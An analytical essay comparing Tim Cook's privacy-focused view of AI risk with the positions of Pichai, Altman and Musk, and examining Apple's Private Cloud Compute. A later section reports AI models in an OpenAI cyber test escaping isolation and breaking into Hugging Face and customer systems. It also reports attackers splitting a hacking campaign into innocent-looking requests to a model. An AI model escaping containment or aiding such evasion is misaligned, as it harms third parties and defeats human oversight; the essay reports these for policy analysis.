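# Tim Cook's privacy framing of AI compared with the views of Zuckerberg, Pichai, Altman and Musk

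## What Tim Cook says about AI and its dangers

Tim Cook was chief executive of Apple from August 2011 until 31 August 2026, and has been executive chairman of its board since then. When he talks about responsible AI, he mostly talks about privacy. In this privacy framing, protecting personal data and giving users control over it are central to building AI well.

Four other executives are useful comparisons because their companies build the kind of AI that worries people most. Sundar Pichai runs Google, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and is known for releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left, and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Apple has turned to OpenAI and Google for some of its AI features.

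A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Frontier risk is the large-scale harm that such models could cause or enable, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Someone can worry a great deal about AI-assisted cyberattacks without expecting AI to kill everyone, though people often treat the two kinds of risk as the same.

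The five men differ over which harm matters most, what causes it, who should prevent it, and how. Cook has answered these questions bit by bit, in speeches and interviews from 2017 to 2026.

### Technology has no aims of its own

Cook (2017), in *Apple CEO Tim Cook at MIT Commencement*, told MIT graduates that technology is capable of great things but "doesn't want anything", so its purpose has to come from people's values and their commitments to family and community. He then said he wasn't worried about AI giving computers the ability to think like humans. He was more concerned about "people thinking like computers without values or compassion, without concern for consequences". The dangers he had listed a moment earlier were typical of 2017: threats to security and privacy, fake news, and social media that turns antisocial.

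His position has barely changed since. In a March 2026 interview for Apple's fiftieth anniversary, he told the ABC presenter Michael Strahan that technology "doesn't wanna be good, and it doesn't wanna be bad". *Tim Cook talks Apple's 50th anniversary, future of AI and privacy* (Najib, Simon and Brady, 2026) reports that he said whether AI is good or bad depends on the user and the inventor.

Cook's premise is plainly right for a phone. It also fits some of the risks of frontier AI. If someone uses a model to plan a biological attack, the harm does lie in the hands of the user. The premise fits loss of control badly, because the worry there is that a system trained to pursue some goal does something that neither its user nor its maker intended. One could stretch "the hands of the inventor" to cover this, since the inventor trained the system and should have tested it. But then the hard question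 is whether the inventor knows how to build it safely, which takes more than good values.

In another anniversary interview, with the YouTuber Nikias Molina, Cook went further, saying that if you always try to enrich someone's life and keep that person at the center, your creations will be "good for the world, not bad for the world" (quoted in AppleInsider, 2026). This is probably his least convincing claim on the subject. A model that does what its user wants will also do what a user with bad intentions wants, and the people harmed may never have used the product.

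### Personal data as the main danger

The harm Cook has described in most detail comes from companies that collect personal data and use it against the people it describes. In *International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners Keynote*, delivered in Brussels in October 2018, Cook (2018) argued that companies gather scraps of information about people's likes, friends, conversations and fears, each harmless enough on its own. They assemble and trade these scraps until they have a lasting profile, and may know a person better than that person does. In his account, algorithms then use the profile to select increasingly extreme content, until mild preferences harden into convictions. Cook called the trade a "Data-Industrial Complex" and the result surveillance.

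So privacy, for Cook, was never only about keeping secrets. The harms at the far end of his chain are manipulation and political division, and he put data collection at the start because he thought it made the rest possible. He backed a comprehensive federal privacy law in the United States and wanted it to rest on four rights:

- Data minimization: companies should strip identifying details from customer data, or not collect it in the first place.
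- Knowledge: users should always know what data a company collects and what for. Cook called anything less a sham.
- Access: users should find it easy to get a copy of their data, correct it and delete it.
- Security, which he described as the foundation of trust and of all the other privacy rights.

He turned to AI only after this. He said that advancing it by collecting huge personal profiles was "laziness, not efficiency", and that AI would have to respect human values, including privacy, to be truly smart. If the industry got this wrong, he said, "the dangers are profound". The phrase "human values, including privacy" leaves room for other values, but privacy is the only one for which he proposed rules.

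Fortune (2018), reporting on an interview Cook gave that same month, noted the common view that more data makes systems smarter, though this depends partly on the technique. Apple used differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to the data it collects from users so that it can learn about them as a group without identifying anyone. The later development of language models supports Cook's charge of laziness on a narrow point, because developers trained them largely on enormous quantities of text from the web and books and didn't need a dossier on every user. His argument is limited, though, because a model can learn dangerous biology from published papers, and a ban on dossiers wouldn't prevent that.

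The argument also suited Apple, though that doesn't make it wrong. Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, while Google and Facebook depend on targeted advertising. In the interview that Fortune covered, Cook said Apple could never have a data breach like the one Facebook had just had, because Apple had chosen not to build detailed profiles of its customers.

### Privacy law first

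Cook's clearest statement about what governments should do came in June 2024, on the day Apple announced Apple Intelligence, the AI features built into its devices. In *An interview with Apple CEO Tim Cook on the company's new AI*, Washington Post columnist Josh Tyrangiel asked him for the best and worst things about two government documents. One was President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The other was a road map for AI legislation that a bipartisan group of senators had published a few weeks earlier.

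Cook said he wouldn't want to critique either one. He said the foundation for any kind of regulation was a significant, comprehensive privacy law. Once the country had that, it might become more obvious what else it needed, but "at the root of everything is privacy". He added that AI made such a law even more important.

There is a reasonable case for starting with privacy law. Many AI products handle personal data, so a privacy law would cover a large part of the industry, including companies that will never train a frontier model. Lawmakers also know how to write one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Cook praised in Brussels, was in force by 2018, while nobody had comparable experience with rules for frontier models.

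This position has two problems. The first is that if other AI rules have to wait for a privacy law, they may wait a long time. Cook asked for a federal law in 2018, asked again in a June 2022 letter to the Senate, and was still asking two years later. In the letter, which MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Writes Letter to U.S. Senate* (2022) reproduced, he argued that only Congress could protect all Americans and that its inaction left a patchwork of rules. The second problem is that it's hard to see how a privacy law would make the rest "more obvious". Enforcing data rights shows regulators what companies collect and keep, but not whether a model can help someone break into a power grid. The safety-test reports in Biden's order were at least meant to address that kind of question.

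Laptop Mag's *Generative AI was never off the table* (2024) quoted Cook from another interview that June as saying that Apple already viewed privacy as a fundamental human right and was "not waiting" for Congress to legislate. Apple acts on its own where it can, running models on the device where possible and sending larger requests to Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed so that Apple can't read them.

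### Extinction, guardrails and self-regulation

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no law and did not explain how extinction might happen. The statement was deliberately short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign.

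Of the five men, only Altman signed, although Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also did. Musk did not sign, but in March 2023 he had signed a different open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. A missing signature is weak evidence of what someone thinks. Cook's answer to ABC, which asked him about the matter about a week later, is better evidence of his view.

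Saul, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, where existential risk is a regular topic, posted a partial transcript. The interviewer asked what concerned Cook about AI. Cook said that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had great promise but could be powerful enough to raise worries about bias, misinformation and "maybe worse in some cases". When the interviewer pointed out that leaders in the field had used the word extinction, Cook replied that the field needed regulation and guardrails. He said the technology was moving so fast that regulation would struggle to keep up, so it was "incumbent on companies, as well, to regulate themselves".

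One commenter under Saul's post found this chilling and accused Cook of ducking the question. He did duck the question of extinction, neither accepting nor rejecting the possibility before going straight to the remedy. But he said companies should regulate themselves "as well", so he was asking for both self-regulation and government regulation, and he predicted that government regulation would lag. The Decoder's *Apple CEO Tim Cook uses ChatGPT, but urges caution* summarized him as leaving regulation up to the companies, which comes close to the unfair reading that he wanted them to police themselves in place of governments.

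His reason for the prediction, that law can't keep pace with AI, is weaker than it looks. Data collection had also changed quickly, yet he had wanted a law to govern it since at least 2018. He could have argued that a right to delete your data stays the same whatever the technology, while a rule about dangerous capabilities has to follow what the newest models can do, but he didn't say this to ABC. His temperament may explain his position as much as his logic does. In the 2018 interview that Fortune covered, he called himself "not a pro-regulation kind of person" and then made an exception for privacy.

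Apple's self-regulation also leaves a gap, because other companies make the most capable models. Cook more or less acknowledged this in December 2024, when the magazine WIRED asked him about OpenAI's goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. In the passages quoted by MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Opens Up About AI Plans*, he said that some things needed guardrails and that Apple thought hard about what it would and wouldn't do. He then added, "I hope that others are as well," which is a weak policy towards competitors.

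In July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that Apple had signed the voluntary AI commitments that seven other companies had accepted a year earlier. The companies promised, among other things, to test new models before release for dangers including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Apple thus signed a document that treats frontier risk as serious, but the commitments required little of Apple. They carried no penalty, and the testing applied to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, which Apple was not obviously building.

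In the WIRED interview Cook also said that AGI was "a ways away, at a minimum", and that "We'll sort out along the way what the guardrails need to be". Good product companies handle most faults this way, by shipping a product, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. The approach works if AI improves gradually and the early failures are small enough to learn from, but people who worry about existential risk fear that the first serious failure could be one that nobody can undo. Cook's remark therefore depends on a forecast of how AI will develop, and he gave no argument for it in the published excerpts.

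Cook does not deny that AI is dangerous. In the Washington Post interview he said he knew that "a parade of horribles" could occur. AppleInsider highlighted that passage at the time, along with his condition that AI would improve human life only if people kept the rails on it. Cook would not promise that Apple Intelligence would never hallucinate, that is, present falsehoods as fact. But he didn't tell the Post which dangers he had in mind, and the safeguard he offered was Apple's commitment to being thoughtful. He also called AI an inevitable outcome of earlier innovations, a view that leaves little point in asking whether anyone should hold off building it.

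### Executive chairman

Apple announced in April 2026 that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would succeed Cook as chief executive, and Ternus took over on 1 September. *Tim Cook meets EU chief Ursula von der Leyen, discusses child safety* (Mendes, 2026) quotes Apple's description of Cook's new job, which includes "engaging with policymakers around the world". Cook now has regular access to the people who would write any rules for frontier AI.

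He took up the post as debate revived over whether advanced AI could escape human control. An Associated Press report carried by ABC11 in mid-September, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), attributed the revival to warnings from the chief executives of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later Cook met the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, at Apple's headquarters to discuss children's safety online. Albanese said afterwards that Cook regarded Australia's curbs on social media as world-leading, according to Reuters' *Apple's Tim Cook sees Australia's social media curbs as 'world-leading', PM says* (2026), and Apple pointed reporters to a post in which Cook mentioned controls that help keep children safe online. Brown (2026), in *'Proud moment': What tech giants told PM on social ban*, adds that Albanese also called for a discussion of a global framework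 for AI and said that humans must remain in control. The meeting was private, and anything Cook may have said there about AI isn't public.

That same week, around the United Nations General Assembly in New York, Cook met Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She said afterwards that they had discussed privacy, child safety and ways to give parents more control over their children's digital world (Sobotka, 2026, *Tim Cook se setkal se šéfkou Evropské komise*). On 6 October Cook was in Strasbourg to see members of the European Parliament. eNCA's *Apple's Cook praises EU over efforts to protect children online* (2026) quotes him welcoming the debate over a proposed EU law that would keep children under 13 off social media and give those aged 13 and 14 restricted accounts through a parent.

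Child safety is a new emphasis for Cook, but he approaches it much as he approaches AI. He wants parents to control their children's devices, as he wants users to control their own, and he is still concerned about personal data. In December 2025 he met members of the US House of Representatives to argue against a bill that could have made Apple verify users' ages and perhaps collect sensitive data about children.

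In the published accounts of these occasions, Cook doesn't mention frontier AI. The closest comment from Apple that autumn came from its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, and is reported only third-hand. According to InternetUA's *Apple попереджає про небезпеки ШІ на тлі зростання невдоволення технологічними перегонам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a column on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, Joswiak dismissed the most radical supporters of the technology race as a fringe of Silicon Valley. The columnist thought Apple could gain if the public grew more sceptical of the pursuit of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

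## What Apple's privacy design protects against, and what it leaves open

Apple built a chain of systems to address Cook's concern about personal data. To see what they do, suppose someone asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to read a letter from a hospital and draft a message to an employer about time off.

### From the phone to the server

A model on the phone handles tasks that are small enough. The user's data then never leaves the device, so there is no central store for a thief to attack. *Private Cloud Compute*, the technical description Apple published in June 2024, presents on-device processing as the cornerstone of the company's approach, since users control the hardware and Apple has no special access to it.

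Phones have limited memory and batteries, though, so Apple sends harder requests to its servers. Apple can encrypt an iMessage all the way from one phone to another because it never needs to know what the message says. A language model, however, needs the text of a letter to summarize it. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on encrypted data, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment of Apple's design, points out that the technique doesn't yet scale to large language models. The server therefore has to process the letter unencrypted, and Apple has to make sure that nobody else can read it, during processing or afterward.

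Apple set five requirements for the system:

- Stateless computation: the server uses the data only to answer the request, and deletes it once the answer has gone back.
- Enforceable guarantees: the protection has to come from the technology itself. A written policy against looking isn't enough.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's own engineers have no back door into a running server, even during an outage.
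- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen person's data without attacking the whole system, which Apple would probably notice.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software that Apple says they run.

The phone leaves the user's identity out of the request and sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. A load balancer that doesn't know who is asking then offers the phone a small group of servers. Each server supplies cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, and the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it.

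Outsiders can check this because Apple records a fingerprint of every software version in a public log, which it can't alter without detection. Phones send data only to servers whose software fingerprint is in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software, along with tools for studying it on a Mac, and to pay researchers who find serious flaws. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a version and publishing it, so a bad version could run for weeks before outsiders could inspect it, although Apple couldn't later hide that it had run.

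Trail of Bits called the design exceptional and said it went beyond most other cloud AI. That seems right, because Apple gives experts a way to check whether it keeps its privacy promises, while most companies ask customers to trust a policy.

The third route sends the user's question outside Apple's system. Under a deal with OpenAI, which Apple announced in June 2024 and Musk immediately attacked, Siri can ask the user for permission to pass a question to ChatGPT. Apple said it would obscure the user's internet address and that OpenAI wouldn't store the request, but OpenAI's data policies apply if users connect their own ChatGPT accounts. For this route, users rely on both companies' promises, and researchers have no public log to check.

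### Google's models under Apple's rules

In January 2026, Apple turned to a second supplier, Google. In a joint statement, the companies announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" available. Apple builds these models with Google's technology and runs them under its own name, whereas under the ChatGPT deal Siri hands the user over to ChatGPT.

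The statement also said Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute. AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data* (2026) treated this as settling the privacy question. At that point, Private Cloud Compute ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centers.

Apple widened what the name "Private Cloud Compute" covered in June, when it presented the new Siri. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the new models range from small ones on the device to large ones in the cloud, and that the most demanding work now runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. That work includes complex reasoning and "agentic" tasks, in which the model takes actions by using other software. The January statement was still accurate, but only because of this wider meaning.

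Apple says the same five requirements apply on Google's premises. It keeps complete control of the software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. It also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware in the system. Technologies from at least two independent vendors must verify the software wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Still, users now depend on hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google as well as Apple, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

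### Criticism of the privacy claim

Critics have attacked Apple's privacy record for years, mostly over services other than Private Cloud Compute. The most serious charge is that Apple left its Chinese customers' data exposed to their government. The New York Times reported in May 2021 that Apple had agreed to keep these customers' iCloud data, such as photos, contacts and emails, in data centers where employees of a state-owned company managed the computers, and that the keys to unlock the data were in the same buildings. Security experts and Apple engineers told the paper that Apple could hardly stop the Chinese government from accessing the data. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users in China.

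This is hard to reconcile with Cook's description of privacy as a fundamental human right. Apple could answer that it has to obey local law or leave, and that leaving might push its customers onto phones with weaker protection. That may be true, but it means the right extends only as far as the local government allows.

Another complaint is that Cook's Brussels speech focused on the harm done by businesses that depend on personal data, while Apple was taking a large share of the income of the biggest one, Google. Court documents from the US antitrust case against Google showed that it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Apple has also been criticized over Siri. In 2019 The Guardian reported that contractors who graded Siri's answers regularly heard private conversations. Apple apologized and made the practice opt-in, and in January 2025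 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

None of this shows a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. If anything, the Siri episode is a good reason to build a server whose operators can't listen.

### Four principles and one architecture

Apple published four principles for responsible AI in June 2024, alongside its first Apple Intelligence models. It said it would give users intelligent tools and respect how they choose to use them, represent users around the world without repeating stereotypes, design with care, and protect privacy. Under "design with care", Apple promised to take precautions at every stage to identify how its tools might cause harm or how people might misuse them.

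That third principle is the only one that could cover frontier risk, and it is much less developed than the fourth. For privacy, Apple has the five requirements, the public log, a bounty program and an internal organization to oversee it. *Privacy Governance* describes a steering committee that the company's top lawyer chairs and that includes the executive in charge of AI strategy. Staff assess the privacy risks of major products, assign a risk level to every use of data and review it again after one or two years. The assessments also cover whether an algorithm is making decisions about people and how those decisions affect their rights.

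Outsiders can inspect Apple's software to check whether the company keeps its privacy promise, but they have much less evidence of how carefully it looked for dangerous capabilities. Apple's 2024 technical report on its models describes a list of more than fifty kinds of unsafe content, including illegal activities, that the company used in training and testing. That list does not set a limit on what a model may be able to do before Apple declines to release it.

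### A medical letter and a cyberattack

There is little published criticism of Cook for sidestepping frontier risk. The clearest example comes from the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who accused him of ducking the question about extinction. The groups that press AI companies hardest mostly don't focus on Apple. The Future of Life Institute, which grades leading AI developers on safety, didn't include Apple in its 2025 reports. The case against Cook's framing therefore has to rest mainly on how Apple's system works.

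In the hospital letter example, Apple's guarantee gives the patient nearly everything they could want, because no employee can read the letter and no advertiser can buy it. The patient's remaining worry is whether the summary is correct.

If someone asks for help breaking into a company's network, the same privacy guarantee protects the attacker. The potential victim isn't Apple's customer, hasn't agreed to anything and doesn't benefit from the encryption. Any protection for the victim must come from Apple's separate safety measures, which are the model's training to refuse such requests and the filters around it. For example, Apple checks both the prompt and the answer for unsafe content in apps that use its on-device model.

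A company can filter requests even if none of its staff can read them. The server has to decrypt a request to answer it, and an automatic filter there can check the text and block the request without anyone seeing it.

Apple's privacy design makes it harder to detect skilled attackers, who spread their work over many requests. Its servers keep no record of a request and can't link it to the same person's earlier ones. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations. The attackers had split the job into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Anthropic could investigate the activity over several days, ban the accounts and warn the victims. If Apple's servers work as designed, Apple would have no records with which to conduct a similar investigation.

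Apple could partly remedy this. It lets certain approved statistics leave its servers, so it could presumably count how often its filters block a request for help with an attack, without keeping the requests. It could also have the phone look for suspicious patterns, since the phone can identify its owner. Apple proposed a similar on-device check in 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud. Privacy researchers objected that governments could demand the same check for other material, and Apple dropped the plan.

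This gap in monitoring probably hasn't mattered very much so far. A serious attacker can find more capable models than Siri's, and anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can download an open-weight model and run it at home. But the gap grows as Apple puts stronger models behind the same privacy protections, and in June 2026 it added models built for complex reasoning and for taking actions.

### The July 2026 break-in

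An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is a difficult case for Cook's premise that technology "doesn't want anything." According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the guardrails on advanced models and told them to attempt advanced attacks, to test their cyber abilities. The test environment was supposed to be highly isolated, but the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get information they needed for their task.

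OpenAI soon found that the models had also reached customers' systems at other AI infrastructure companies, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer security agency. On 1 August, ARY News' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026) carried a Reuters report of further escapes.

Cook could defend his premise here, because people at OpenAI chose the task, lowered the guardrails and built an environment that leaked. We need not suppose that the models had desires of their own, and one could say that the fault lay in the hands of the inventor, as he told ABC in March. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the episode also suited OpenAI, because its investors take stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful.

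 Even so, nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face. Better containment might have prevented it, whatever anyone's values.

The episode also shows that frontier risk can overlap with Cook's concern about privacy. It was a loss of control, but also a potential privacy harm, because a model that breaks into customers' systems can expose personal data. The kind of privacy law Cook wants might punish such a breach afterwards, but it barely addresses how to contain a model during a test. Checking models before release would not have been enough either. President Trump had signed an order in June creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before they go public, but one of the models involved was an unreleased experiment.

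Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, called the break-in a warning shot and said that developers should stop making models smarter. Whether or not he is right, the break-in matters to Apple because its privacy guarantee now depends partly on data centers that capable AI agents might one day attack.

### What can be said for Apple

Apple's best defense used to be that it doesn't build frontier models. It buys its most capable technology from a supplier that is better placed to test for dangerous abilities, and Google does test Gemini models for these under its own safety framework. That defense has been weaker since the 2026 agreement. Google can test the technology before handing it over, but if Apple's guarantees hold, neither company can watch how people use the result. Apple also adapts the models and connects them to its own software,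 so Google's tests of the original may not cover everything Apple's version can do.

The defense of Cook's priorities is stronger. Companies already misuse the personal data of millions of people, so using political influence to push for a privacy law has a fair chance of doing some good. That justifies working on privacy, but not delaying other rules until a privacy law passes.

One can also argue that a company is responsible first for what it ships. Apple ships to more than two billion active devices, so even ordinary errors matter. In December 2024 the BBC complained that an Apple Intelligence summary of its news alerts falsely said a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended summaries for news apps the next month. This was the ship-and-fix method Cook described to WIRED, and it worked tolerably well because a false headline can be corrected.

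### Pledges and shareholder votes

Apple has made few formal commitments on frontier risk. The voluntary White House commitments required little of Apple when it signed them, but its Gemini-based models very likely exceed the threshold for the promised testing. The signatories said the commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues, so they still apply to Apple.

Apple did not join a more demanding pledge, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed. So did Samsung, Apple's main rival in phones, which makes it harder to argue that the pledge was only for AI laboratories.

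The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Google and OpenAI were on the European Commission's first list of signatories that August, but Apple wasn't. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, so Apple's absence is better evidence of how willing it is to make promises than of what the law requires of it.

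Shareholders have also pressed Apple on AI, but on other grounds. In February 2024 a fund linked to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked the company to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines. Apple opposed the proposal, arguing that such a report could reveal business strategy. The proposal failed with about 37.5% of the vote, a high share for one that management opposes, and less than four months later Apple published its four principles. In 2025 shareholders also rejected a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for a report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI. The first proposal was mainly about workers and discrimination and the second about data, so we can't infer from either vote what investors think about frontier risk.

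### John Ternus

Cook's successor, John Ternus, has so far kept to the same approach. In an interview before he took over, quoted in Inside Retail's *Can product man John Ternus steer Apple through the AI age*, he said that Apple never thinks about "shipping a technology", only about using technology to ship amazing products. He repeated the point to WIRED's Steven Levy in the autumn of 2026. *Apple's New CEO Isn't Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026) quotes him as saying "We don't want to ship AI for AI's sake" and that what matters is whether people love the result.

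Levy also asked Ternus about AI safety. According to InternetUA's summary, Ternus said that current models can already carry out complex tasks, so Apple pays particular attention to cybersecurity, reliability and protecting user data. Ternus went slightly further than Cook by starting from what the models can do, since Cook usually started from what companies collect. But the issues Ternus listed still concerned Apple's own products and customers. He took no direct position on government regulation, which other leading AI companies were calling for by then.

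## Pichai and Altman on government regulation

Sundar Pichai argued with Apple about privacy before he said much about regulating AI. In May 2019 he wrote in the New York Times that privacy "cannot be a luxury good" that only buyers of premium products can afford. Business Insider's *Google's CEO took a subtle swing at Apple in a new op-ed* suggested this could be a jab at Apple, and it's hard to read it any other way. He also asked Congress for a comprehensive federal privacy law, as Cook had the previous autumn.

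The jab has some merit, because Apple's design protects people who own Apple devices, while anyone can use Google's search engine for free. But advertisers pay for that search engine, and AppleInsider's *Google's Pichai claims privacy is a focus* replied that Google was far from a bastion of privacy while its advertising relied on identifiable data. A privacy law would address this better than either company's products, because it would cover people whatever phone they own.

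### Pichai: start from the laws we have

Since then, Pichai has usually held that the main danger of AI is misuse and that governments should deal with it, mostly by building on existing law. In September 2019 he told the Financial Times that existing rules might be enough, according to Biometric Update's *Google CEO suggests little new regulation needed for AI*. Four months later he wrote in the same newspaper that AI was too important not to regulate.

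Pichai proposed a modest change that built largely on existing rules. The National reported that he offered the GDPR, the European data protection law that Cook had praised, as a starting point. ITPro's *Google CEO says it's time to regulate AI* explains that he also thought existing frameworks would work for medical devices that use AI, but wanted new rules for newer things such as self-driving cars. He didn't propose an AI regulator, so enforcement would have fallen mostly to the agencies that already police data, medicine and transport. The harms he named, such as deepfakes and abusive facial recognition, came from how people use AI.

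The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) wrote that technology executives were embracing regulation as long as it came on their terms, and TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) compared the article to a preemptive strike. The suspicion was reasonable, because the European Commission was about to publish its plans for AI and Pichai was in Brussels that day to give a speech.

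In March 2023 Pichai declined to commit Google to the six-month pause that Musk and others had requested (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). That May he wrote in the Financial Times again, asking the United States and the European Union to develop "robust" rules together, as City AM's *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns AI is ‘too important not to regulate’* reported. He again proposed no new regulator. A month later Google told the US Commerce Department that it preferred existing agencies, advised by a central standards body, to a "Department of AI", which was similar to what Altman had just asked the Senate for.

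Pichai has said more about AI catastrophe than Cook has. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys human civilization. Pichai gave no number but said the underlying risk was pretty high. He said he was still optimistic because people everywhere would become more likely to unite against the risk as it grew.

This could turn out to be right, and the alarm in 2026 over models that can hack gives it some support. But it depends on people seeing the danger early enough and being able to act without losing to a competitor. Google faces that competitive pressure too. In October 2026 Pichai said the company was moving computing power from its cloud business to frontier research, and he called frontier models a non-negotiable priority (每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026)).

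In a Fox News interview in late 2025, Pichai asked for national rules to replace a patchwork of state laws. Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China* quotes his worry that more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures would make it harder for American companies to compete.

### Google's regulator and Google DeepMind's

Google went further in June 2026 in a policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published under the company's name rather than Pichai's. For everyday uses of AI, the paper proposed applying and sometimes amending existing law, much as Pichai had in 2020. For frontier models, it proposed a new regulator that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee.

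Under this plan, a developer of a frontier model would have to:

- publish a safety framework that says which risks it tests for, what it does when a model crosses a threshold, and how it protects the model from theft
- hire an independent auditor every year to check that it followed the framework
- attest to the regulator, before releasing a materially new model, that it had done so
- give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security.

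The weak point is that auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own rules, and their reports would be confidential. Google wanted tougher audits later, once the regulator had its own standards. Google also wrote that "the greatest risk of all" would be missing out on AI's benefits. That ranking is surprising if one takes Pichai's remark to Fridman seriously.

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a stricter plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in which the standards body would test the models themselves. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks and biological threats, and would look for signs that a model deceives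 people or tries to get around its guardrails. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough. Google's June proposals for frontier AI contain nothing like that. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The plan is not Pichai's. He runs the parent company, but his own public remarks on regulation have been much more general.

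### Altman: a license, then no license, then a brake

Altman focuses on harms from the models themselves, especially loss of control over very capable systems, their use for things like biological weapons, and the concentration of power in a few hands. He blames competition between companies and countries for much of the danger. He wants governments to act, but has changed his position more than once on how they should do it.

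In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Companies would have had to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and allow audits by independent experts. The agency could have revoked a company's license. Two weeks later, Altman signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

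In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He still supported some regulation, but this reversed his earlier support for licensing, since a license that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval. Altman could argue that he had meant the license only for models more capable than those of 2025. The change in politics probably explains the reversal better, since the new administration disliked regulation and Congress was anxious about China.

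The third version came in June 2026, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organization able to coordinate action against catastrophic risk, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). Altman and two colleagues had already proposed an international inspectorate, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, in May 2023. The reason had changed, because Altman and Pachocki now expected AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

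This would require nothing of a company today. But if the organization ever called for a slowdown, a company would have to hold back even if its models had passed every test, which the 2023 license would not have required. OpenAI's first goal in the same text, however, is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki say people will need such systems to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its makers intend. That may be true, but the same system would also speed up the race that a slowdown is meant to limit.

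In July, Altman added an incentive by calling for a US-led international forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). By September, OpenAI was also asking Congress for mandatory national requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief of global affairs, called for common safety rules for the most capable models and a duty to notify any organization whose systems a model had broken into. Altman presumably shares this position.

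### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

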